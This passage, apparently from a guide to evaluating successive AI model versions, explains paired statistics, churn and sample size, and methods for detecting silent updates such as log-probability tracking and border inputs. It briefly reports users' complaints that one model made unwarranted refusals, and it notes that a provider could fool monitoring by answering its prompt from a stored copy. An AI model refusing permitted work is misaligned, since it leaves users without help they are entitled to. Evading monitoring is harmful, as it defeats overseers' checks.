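| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 791 | 55 | 846 |
| GPT-4 wrong | 103 | 92 | 195 |
| Total | 894 | 147 | 1,041 |

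### Unpaired and paired standard errors

Souto and colleagues compared the two percentages with a test that treats the versions as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Under that assumption, a score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.21 points for GPT-4 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The standard error of the difference is

unpaired SE = √(1.21² + 1.08²) = 1.62 points.

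The gain is 2.8 times as large, which gives p ≈ 0.004.

But the two versions answered the same questions, so a paired comparison can remove the luck they share. Write *d* for the newer version's mark on a question minus the older version's, and *d̄* for the average of *d*. The formula given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

paired SE = √( Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

When every answer is simply right or wrong, with *b* questions gained and *c* lost, this is almost exactly

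paired SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*.

For the Brazilian questions, the paired standard error is √(158 − 48²/1,041)/1,041, or 1.20 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 2.3 to 7.0 points, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 for the unpaired interval. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,900 questions per version to be as precise as the paired one is with 1,041.

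McNemar's test, which the radiology researchers also used, needs only the gains and losses. Its test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 48² / 158 = 14.6,

which gives p ≈ 0.0001. GPT-4o's gain is significant by either method.

The method matters more for smaller groups of questions. An education researcher sorted the questions into lower-order questions, which mostly need recall, and higher-order questions, which need interpretation or analysis. The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the gains and losses for each group.

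| Questions | Gained | Lost | Gain in points | p, unpaired | p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lower-order | 43 | 24 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 541 higher-order | 60 | 31 | 5.4 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| All 1,041 | 103 | 55 | 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

The paired test shows an improvement in both groups, whereas someone using the unpaired test might report that GPT-4o had improved only on questions that need reasoning. A significant result in only one group also doesn't show that it improved more than the other. Here the two gains differ by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.4, so there is no good evidence that they differ.

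### Fifty-five losses inside a gain

GPT-4o got 48 more questions right than GPT-4 overall, but it got 55 wrong that GPT-4 had got right. Those 55 make up more than a third of GPT-4o's errors. Churn, the share of questions whose result changed in either direction, was 15.2% (158 of 1,041). Anyone who had come to trust GPT-4 on a topic by checking its answers would have had to check GPT-4o's answers too.

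Similar losses had turned up in other families. *Eureka* (2024) compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on IFEval, a test of instruction following. In six of the nine categories, more than 5% of the items were ones that the older model passed and the newer model failed.

Some of the 55 losses may not be lasting, because each version answered each question only once and a model's answers vary from run to run. If a version had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, 18% of its results would change between two runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The real figure would be lower, because a model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time. The examiner can measure it by running each version twice. The number of results that change between versions is evidence of a real difference only to the extent that it exceeds the number that change between two runs of the same version. The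 net gain is less affected, since random changes in the two directions tend to cancel, and the paired standard error already accounts for what remains.

### Three models that saw only the failures

Souto and colleagues then tested three newer models, but only on the 92 questions that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had missed. OpenAI's o1-preview got 49 of them right (53%), o3 got 44 (48%) and o4-mini-high got 33 (36%). These percentages can't be compared with GPT-4o's 86% or converted into overall scores.

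o1-preview's total could be anything from 49 to 998, because it answered 49 questions correctly and was not tested on 949 others. Adding its 49 to GPT-4o's 894 gives 943, or 90.6%, but that assumes o1-preview would also have answered correctly every question that GPT-4o did. GPT-4o itself missed 55 questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, so the assumption may not hold.

The study also lacks a control. GPT-4o might have got some of the 92 questions right on a second try, because they were chosen for its failures and so are subject to regression to the mean. Without a retest, it is unclear how much of the 53% was new ability. The results also don't show that o3 was worse than o1-preview, since the difference of five questions, or 5.4 points, is smaller than the unpaired standard error of 7.4 points.

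Testing a random sample of the other 949 questions would have fixed most of this problem with modest extra testing. If o1-preview had answered 188 of 200 sampled questions correctly, its estimated total would have been 49 + 0.94 × 949, or about 941, with a 95% margin of about 28 questions (2.7 points).

### Asking each question more than once

Repeating the questions reduces one source of luck but not the other. In Miller's notation, if version A answers each question *K*<sub>A</sub> times and version B answers it *K*<sub>B</sub> times,

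SE² = (*ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / *n*.

*ω*² is the variance across questions in the true difference between the versions, and each *σ*² is the average variance in one version's mark when it answers the same question again. Repeats shrink the *σ*² terms but do not change *ω*².

Miller considers a model whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds. Beyond a handful of answers per question, the money is usually better spent on more questions.

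*ω*² belongs in the formula only if the test questions represent a wider range of similar questions, as examination questions normally do. A company that tests on the exact 50 tasks it runs every night cares only about those tasks, so it can leave *ω*² out and determine whether the score has changed by running enough repeats.

When a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, the examiner should average the ten marks for each question, then apply the paired formula to the 100 averages. The 1,000 results aren't independent, so they shouldn't be treated as separate data points.

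Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a lower-compute way to remove the randomness, because it changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one that it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove, from 1/12 to 1/4.

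### Churn in two open model families

Repeated answers also let researchers judge change on individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small, downloadable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each version answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics.

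The method adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire. For each question,

RCI = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of that difference.

A question has reliably improved if the index is above 1.96 and reliably deteriorated if it is below −1.96.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
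|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

In both families, the small overall gain was the net result of much larger gains and losses. Llama 3.1 improved on balance in law, psychology and economics, and Qwen 3 in physics, psychology and economics. A physicist who upgraded to Llama 3.1 because of its higher total score would have got a worse model for physics. Changes on individual questions were only weakly correlated between the two families (0.11).

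Cacioli also checked how well a single answer per question, at a temperature of zero, would have detected these changes in Llama. This method missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%. It flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83, or 25%, had not reliably changed. Those 83 are about 5% of all unchanged questions, not 25% as the paper's abstract states. Some of the disagreement between the single answers and the repeated ones may come from their different temperatures.

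The churn figures probably include a lot of noise. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in each family, and it is too small for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli counted a shift of two or more answers out of ten as reliable, but a question that both versions have a 50% chance of answering correctly will shift that far about half the time.

To test the counts against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. Qwen's 306 improvements passed the resulting threshold of 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. This is almost exactly the threshold expected if each of the 560 changes were equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration. The smaller of the two counts can never pass such a test, so its failure isn't evidence that the deteriorations were noise. For Llama, the paper gives two conflicting totals of changed questions, 426 and 591. It reports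 that both improvements and deteriorations exceeded a threshold of 229, but that comparison uses counts from the larger total and a threshold that fits the smaller one. Neither count from the smaller total passes that threshold.

The size of the shifts is better evidence that much of the churn was real. For Qwen, the median reliable change was nine answers out of ten, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama, about 300 questions shifted by four answers or more. Even if both Llama versions had had a 50% chance of answering correctly on every question that could show a change, only about 110 questions would have shifted that far.

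How far this applies to larger models is unknown. On over half of the questions for Llama and two-thirds of those for Qwen, both versions were always right or both were always wrong, so only the remaining questions gave information about change. Cacioli also ran compressed copies of the models, with Qwen 3's thinking mode off.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or patient, or one question translated into several languages. A version that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

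Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

clustered SE = √( Σ<sub>groups</sub> ( Σ<sub>questions in group</sub> (*d* − *d̄*) )² ) / *n*.

If the score differences for questions in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the differences are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary paired one.

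Correcting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated standard errors with and without this correction for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

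### The smallest change a test can detect

Before paying for a run, the examiner should work out whether the test could detect a change of the size that matters. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a true difference of *δ*, the test then needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / *δ*²

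independent questions. In Miller's example, *ω*² is 1/9, the answers have no randomness, and the examiner wants to detect a difference of 3 points. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.111 / 0.03², or 969 questions. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple that number.

If the number of questions is already settled, the same formula gives the minimum detectable change, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For the Brazilian questions it is 3.4 points. When each version answers each question once, the examiner can estimate it from the churn expected between versions:

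minimum detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(churn / *n*).

| Independent questions | Minimum detectable change at 15% churn | At 25% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 points | 14.0 points |
| 300 | 6.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 3,000 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |

By this measure, many published series are too small. In the Japanese radiology examination, if the reconstruction given earlier is right, the results of GPT-4 and GPT-5 differed on 37 of 149 questions. That test could reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more, and the measured gain was 8.7. When a small test produces a significant result, the estimate also tends to be too high, because a modest true gain reaches significance only when chance makes the measured gain larger than the true one.

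Two versions may differ in capability even when a test finds no significant difference between their scores. A 100-question test, for example, will usually miss a true gain of 5 points. The confidence interval is more informative than the significance result alone because it shows which gains and losses are consistent with the data.

### Many comparisons at once

A series soon produces many comparisons, because each new version can be compared on every subject and every kind of question. If nothing has changed and the examiner runs five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 tests it is 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method, which the radiology researchers used, gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes.

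In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to people in distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation on nine qualities, most of them on a scale from 1 to 10. Comparing 22 pairs of successive versions on each quality gave 198 differences, of which about ten would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

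The largest fall, 2.44 points across 26 shared scenarios, was from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on advice restraint, which means holding back advice that the person hasn't asked for. To check whether a fall this large could be chance, given 198 comparisons, Huang and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of 198 differences with no true change. The largest difference was at least 1.71 points in half of the sets, so a fall of that size would have been unremarkable, but only 13 sets contained a difference of 2.44 or more. The fall therefore looks real, especially since the simulation probably overstated the noise by giving every comparison the same spread as the GPT-5 one.

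The next-largest fall on advice restraint, 0.47 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, is much less certain. Its 95% interval (−0.87 to −0.11) excludes zero, but that is weak evidence when there are 198 intervals to choose from.

### A regression that vanished on matched data

An earlier draft of the same paper had reported another fall in advice restraint, of 0.63 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The two versions had been tested on only four of the same scenarios. When Huang and colleagues ran both on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher.

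Four scenarios were too few to support the original claim. Judging by the spread in the later data, a 95% interval based on four would have extended about 2 points on either side of the estimate. The corrected result doesn't establish an improvement either, although the paper calls it one. Its interval runs from −0.13 to +0.75, so the data are compatible with no change.

A confidence interval also can't correct for a biased grader. Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 1.42 points above Sonnet 4.5 on advice restraint, with a confidence interval well above zero. The gain was 1.00 when GPT-5.4 graded the same conversations and 0.38 when GLM-5, a model from another vendor, graded them. All the Opus comparisons above also use Sonnet 4.6's scores.

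Versions need to be tested with the same software as well as the same questions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested whether the effect of an instruction's position in a file differed between Claude models. With Opus 4.7 included, the difference was highly significant (p = 0.0002). But Opus 4.7 had run on a newer release of Claude Code than the other models, and in a different thinking mode. Among the runs with matching software, the difference was not significant (p = 0.327). The study therefore has no sound evidence that the models differ, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The second comparison also can't show that the software caused the original difference, because it leaves out Opus 4.7.

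### Fixing the analysis in advance

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the examiner counts every comparison, including those tried and dropped. The safest course is to write an analysis plan before testing the new version. The plan should specify the main score, the statistical test, the number of answers per question, how to treat blanks and refusals, any groups of questions to be examined separately, and the smallest change that would matter in practice. The examiner can still report analyses thought of later, labelled as exploratory.

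The plan should also specify when testing stops. An examiner who checks the result after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

A dated copy of the plan on a public registry lets readers check that it was written before the data were collected. Cacioli registered the Reliable Change study with the Open Science Framework before collecting data. Huang and colleagues kept their ten hypotheses in internal records and acknowledge that outsiders can't audit them. They did report all ten results, including six that went against the hypotheses.

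They had also forecast that the next version, Opus 4.8, would score between 6.8 and 8.2 on advice restraint, based on the supposed fall in Opus 4.7's score. After the correction put Opus 4.7 at 8.44, they left the forecast unchanged but noted that it would now come true only if the score dropped from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

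## Detecting unannounced changes between releases

A comparison of two versions assumes that each stayed the same for as long as the vendor served it. A silent update, an unannounced change to what the vendor serves under the same name, breaks that assumption. The score recorded at launch may then describe a model that customers no longer get.

Detecting that the served model has changed is a different task from judging whether it got better or worse. Any systematic difference in the output is evidence of a change, even one that no user would notice, so a few very short requests can be enough. Judging quality requires questions with known answers, and hundreds of them if the change is small. Evaluators can therefore save requests by running a change detector all the time and the full fixed test only when the detector signals a change.

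### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a detector that needs only the text of the answers. It has four steps:

1. The examiner chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue for 50 tokens.
2. The examiner collects about ten answers per prompt from a reference and ten from the service under test. For a downloadable model, the reference can be the published weights. For GPT or Claude it has to be a stored sample from the same service, so the examiner must collect it at launch.
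3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then calculates

 distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the new sample) − 2 × (average match between the two).

4. The program pools all the answers, deals them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. This is called a permutation test.

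Suppose the answers are single words. The model used to reply "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, but now replies "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two old answers match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18. If nothing had changed, the distance would differ from zero only by chance.

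With ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included watermarking (biasing word choice so the text can be identified later) and quantization (storing the weights as less precise numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run). The prompts needn't match the subject of the change. Fine-tuning a model on computer code also shifted its continuations of Wikipedia text enough to detect.

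In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model from Meta as served by one provider. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The distance between two endpoints is a poor measure of how much they differ in quality. On a set of programming tasks, it explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs were far apart but about equally inaccurate, because they failed in different ways.

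Passing the test is also weak evidence that nothing changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of AI models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinguishable from the official model's on two benchmarks. But the paper cautions that a pass doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the official model, because the test covers only the prompts sampled.

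A related method shows more about what has changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared the distributions of features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They could use this test to tell models apart, but the five OpenAI models they compared ranged from the small text-ada-001 to a version of GPT-3.5. The differences between these models are much larger than those a typical silent update would make.

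### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services return each token with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. These contain far more information than the token alone, because a shift in a candidate's probability from 60% to 55% is visible in a single reply.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" as the whole prompt and request one token of output. The log probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, because a server processes each request alongside other people's and may send successive requests to different chips. The method therefore averages over repeated requests. If *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the old sample, *b̄*ᵢ is its average in the new one, and *m* tokens appear in the replies, the statistic is

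*S* = (1/*m*) × Σ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|.

A token missing from one reply's list gets the lowest value on that list. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 last week and average −0.3, −1.6 and −4.1 now. Then *S* is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or 0.2. A permutation test, run as before, shows whether 0.2 is larger than the usual variation.

A prompt of one meaningless letter is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, which affects its output for almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about 1% better.

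To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models in 290 ways, by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. The accuracy measure in the table is the chance that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
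| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume one pass through each method's prompts every hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so the ten samples in each test take ten hours to collect. The algebra questions are in effect a small fixed test, compared question by question, and their interval overlaps with log-probability tracking's. Tracking's clear advantages are its lower price and its sensitivity to the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions reliably detected deletions only at about one in 16. The same team designed the benchmark and the winning method, and none of the altered models had more than 8 billion parameters.

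### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025, sending each the prompt "x" every hour. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The other three included one on xAI's Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

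Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but that doesn't explain the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Downloadable weights therefore don't guarantee that a hosted model will stay the same.

Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is encouraging for anyone who tests its models through the API. But zero detections in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year per endpoint. The alarm rule was also strict, because the researchers couldn't confirm changes and wanted few false alarms. *S* had to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations and also exceed 1.0, a value at which the listed probabilities have typically shifted by a factor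 of about 2.7. The single steps of fine-tuning that the method could detect in the laboratory might not have triggered the alarm. The result also doesn't extend to ChatGPT, where OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under one name.

Some of the 37 changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

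This kind of tracking needs log probabilities, and only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also restrict access further, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the monitoring prompt and answer it from a stored copy.

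### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got similar sensitivity from the output text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, and sample responses to them at the lowest available temperature.

Temperature matters because the model divides its internal scores by it before turning them into probabilities. If one token leads another by *d*, and no others are close, the chance of drawing the leader is

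1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update turns an exact tie into a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leader's chance rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. A prompt that used to produce two different tokens now produces only one. On an ordinary prompt, low temperature has the opposite effect. The leading token was already certain to appear, and a small change in its lead makes no difference.

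Exact ties should be very rare, but servers round their numbers and add small variations, so near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the examiner sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The examiner then samples each chosen prompt fifty more times to form the reference. Each later check takes only three samples from each of five prompts. One prompt would not be enough, because a prompt evenly tied between two tokens still gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time.

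On an enlarged version of the same benchmark, this method scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, run at a temperature of zero, scored 0.61 for a similar amount and 0.88 for $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. This time there was some confirmation, because the provider Together AI had stated in its changelog that it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January. Requests using the original model's name still worked, so a customer who didn't read the changelog would have had no warning.

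The method fails when the examiner can't see the first token. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't see it for two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock because the reasoning was hidden. The method also requires control over the temperature, which Anthropic no longer allows for its newer Claude models. Border inputs are specific to each model, so the examiner has to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids that search by using one fixed set of prompts for every model.

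### Seventy-eight questions a day

A repeated benchmark can show both that a model changed and whether it got better or worse, but it needs many more answers. LiveNerf, a project that tests whether models get worse after launch, shows how many. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports the project's first results for Claude Opus 5.5.

NinjaHawk first asked Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 questions from public tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge four times. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and was either always right or always wrong on roughly 97% of the questions. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. It ran them every day through a pinned version of Claude Code, starting on 24 September 2026, two and a half days after the model's launch.

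| Window | Median answer length in tokens | Correct | Change from baseline in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten days (baseline) | 588 | 58.4% | |
| Second ten days | 606 | 59.2% | +0.7 (1.8) |
| Third ten days | 594 | 57.1% | −1.5 (1.8) |

Neither change is close to significant. The minimum detectable change was about 6.6 points per window, partly because NinjaHawk had chosen in advance to require 99% confidence instead of the usual 95%. On this panel, 6.6 points is only about five questions, which would move the score on the original set of 2,336 by 0.2 points if the other results stayed the same. Screening therefore made the test far more sensitive than its size suggests. Because the baseline came from new runs, luck in choosing the questions didn't distort the comparison.

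NinjaHawk also made some changes to test whether the panel would detect them. Few monitoring projects do this, and the results are more informative than the daily scores.

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Effort lowered from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Effort lowered from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 used in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

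None of the falls in accuracy was significant, even at the 95% level, so the panel couldn't distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor by accuracy. The daily windows contain more answers than these trials did, but may still have had too few. With a standard error of 1.8 points, a true fall of 4 points would reach the 99% threshold in only a little over a third of windows. NinjaHawk therefore claims only that the panel detected no lasting change in accuracy, not that Anthropic didn't change the model.

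Answer length was a much clearer signal than accuracy. Median output varied by about 3% between the three windows, so a 26% fall would have stood out. Lowering the reasoning effort shortens the output on nearly every question, including those the model still gets right, but it reduces accuracy only on questions where the extra work made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Each answer's token count can also show a partial change, which a single right-or-wrong mark can't.

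Answer length is an imperfect signal of unannounced changes. Anthropic's brevity instruction of April 2026 could have shortened answers without changing effort, and a provider could quantize a model without shortening its answers. A change in length is a reason to run the full test but can't replace it.

The quality of the panel's questions was another weakness. A review of 80 questions, two of which NinjaHawk later excluded, found eight apparently wrong answer keys and about 30 ambiguous questions. As earlier examples showed, questions with mixed results tend to include faulty ones. A wrong key does little harm to change detection, since a shift in the answers still changes the score. But it can make an improvement look like a decline, because a model that starts answering the question correctly loses the mark. NinjaHawk kept the panel frozen and published a separate analysis of how much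 the faults mattered.

### A broader daily test

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is designed for breadth rather than sensitivity. It has about 100 pass-or-fail tests in 11 groups, such as identifying birds, reading transit maps, decoding ciphers and counting the clothes in a closet. It covers 16 models from seven providers, and a complete run costs under $50. The questions are private, and the results appear on a public dashboard.

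Between 17 and 31 August 2026, scores varied from day to day and some models swapped ranks, but none showed a steady trend. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that models may both improve and degrade after release. The data don't support that conclusion, because the main analysis includes no test of whether the changes in score exceed ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, a difference of about one question. Two models that close would often swap ranks even if neither changed. The more expensive models also ran less often than daily, so they have few data points.

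In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped on 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced on X that it had changed the model after release. The dip may have been an early sign of that change, but it was small and lasted two days, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues noticed its significance after the announcement. Collecting ten answers per question each day, instead of one, would have made it much easier to tell whether the model had changed.

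GardenBench could still catch changes that LiveNerf would miss, because it includes images and marks an answer wrong if the model adds text that the instructions forbid, so a change in formatting would lower the score. LiveNerf is better at detecting a small change in how well one model reasons. Neither covers long conversations or extended coding work, where many users first notice problems.

According to Chauvin and colleagues, an earlier attempt to detect unannounced changes, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day in 2025 and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

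### What users' complaints are worth

Users try a service on far more varied tasks than any benchmark does, and they have noticed problems that a company's own evaluations missed. This happened in both of Anthropic's documented cases, the infrastructure faults of 2025 and the Claude Code changes of 2026, when users complained before the company explained what had gone wrong.

Complaints also follow launches that involve no silent update. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that in April 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Claude Code users filed 35 complaints about unwarranted refusals, more than in any earlier month. Within a week of Opus 5's release in July, users were complaining that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large amounts of code to fix small bugs. These users were comparing a new version with the old one, so their complaints are evidence about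 the release, not about drift after it.

The number of complaints is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were using the product. If usage doubles, complaints can double while the service stays the same. Complaints from April 2026 are especially hard to interpret because Opus 4.7 came out halfway through the month and Anthropic was changing Claude Code at the same time. NinjaHawk also describes people being impressed by a new model for a week or two and then starting to find it worse. They may be noticing limitations that were there from the start.

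User complaints are most useful for deciding what to test. If someone reports that Claude forgets its earlier decisions when they resume a session after lunch, an examiner can try the same thing with a pinned older version of the software. Several independent reports of the same symptom, starting on the same day, deserve more attention than a larger number of general complaints that the model has become stupid.

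### A monitoring routine

The choice of detector depends on what the service returns. If it provides log probabilities, an hourly one-token request costs almost nothing. If it doesn't provide them but accepts a temperature of zero and returns the first token, border inputs are the next cheapest option. Otherwise, the examiner can store a sample of answers at launch and compare a new sample with it every week. Answer lengths are worth logging in every case, since any other test provides them at no extra cost.

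Monitoring should start on the day of release and use the access route that matters to the examiner's readers. A detector on the API would not have detected the changes to Claude Code. The first ten days or so can serve as a baseline. Comparing one part of the baseline with another shows how often the detector raises an alarm when probably nothing has changed. The examiner can then test whether it detects a known change by lowering the effort for a day or substituting the previous version.

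Frequent checks need a stricter threshold than single ones. A test that runs every hour at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year. One remedy is to count only changes that persist, for at least four days in the border-input study. *Behavioral Fingerprints* uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. The examiner can multiply the e-values from successive batches and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often the examiner looks.

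It also helps to send the same prompts, with the same code, to a small open model on the examiner's own computer. If both models' scores change on the same day, the fault is probably in the examiner's software.

A short panel of borderline questions, like LiveNerf's, can run daily if the budget allows. The full fixed test should run at launch and perhaps every month or two after that, even without an alarm, because the detector will miss some changes. For example, a detector that measures one token can't detect a new limit on answer length.

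### When the alarm goes off

The examiner should first repeat the check with new samples, then look at the open model, the model name the service returned, and the vendor's status page and release notes. If the change is still there, the examiner should run the full fixed test the same day, before the vendor changes anything else, with the same harness, settings and number of attempts as at launch.

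The detector has already shown that something changed, so the full test only has to measure the effect on the score. If the score hasn't moved significantly, the examiner should log "changed, with no difference detected", followed by the minimum detectable change. The examiner should also check the churn since the launch run, because gains and losses on individual questions may have cancelled out.

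After detecting an unannounced change, the examiner should mark a visible break in the series, keeping the launch score and adding the new one beside it. The examiner should date the change between the last check that showed no change and the first that showed one. Any other scores collected since the earlier of those two checks are doubtful and should carry a note. Scores from before and after the change should not be averaged, because the average would not describe either version of the model.

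An unannounced update also affects the comparison with the next release. Suppose a version scored 80% at launch and 77% after such an update, and its successor scores 82%. The successor is 2 points better than the version at launch and 5 points better than the updated version customers were using just before the new release. Both comparisons are valid, but a chart that shows only the 5-point gain hides the fact that 3 of those points only reverse the earlier drop.

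After detecting a change, the examiner collects a new baseline and, if using border inputs, searches for new ones. The old reference sample is still worth keeping because vendors sometimes undo an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Comparing new outputs with the old sample can show whether the earlier model has returned.

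## Replacing a test that has leaked or become too easy

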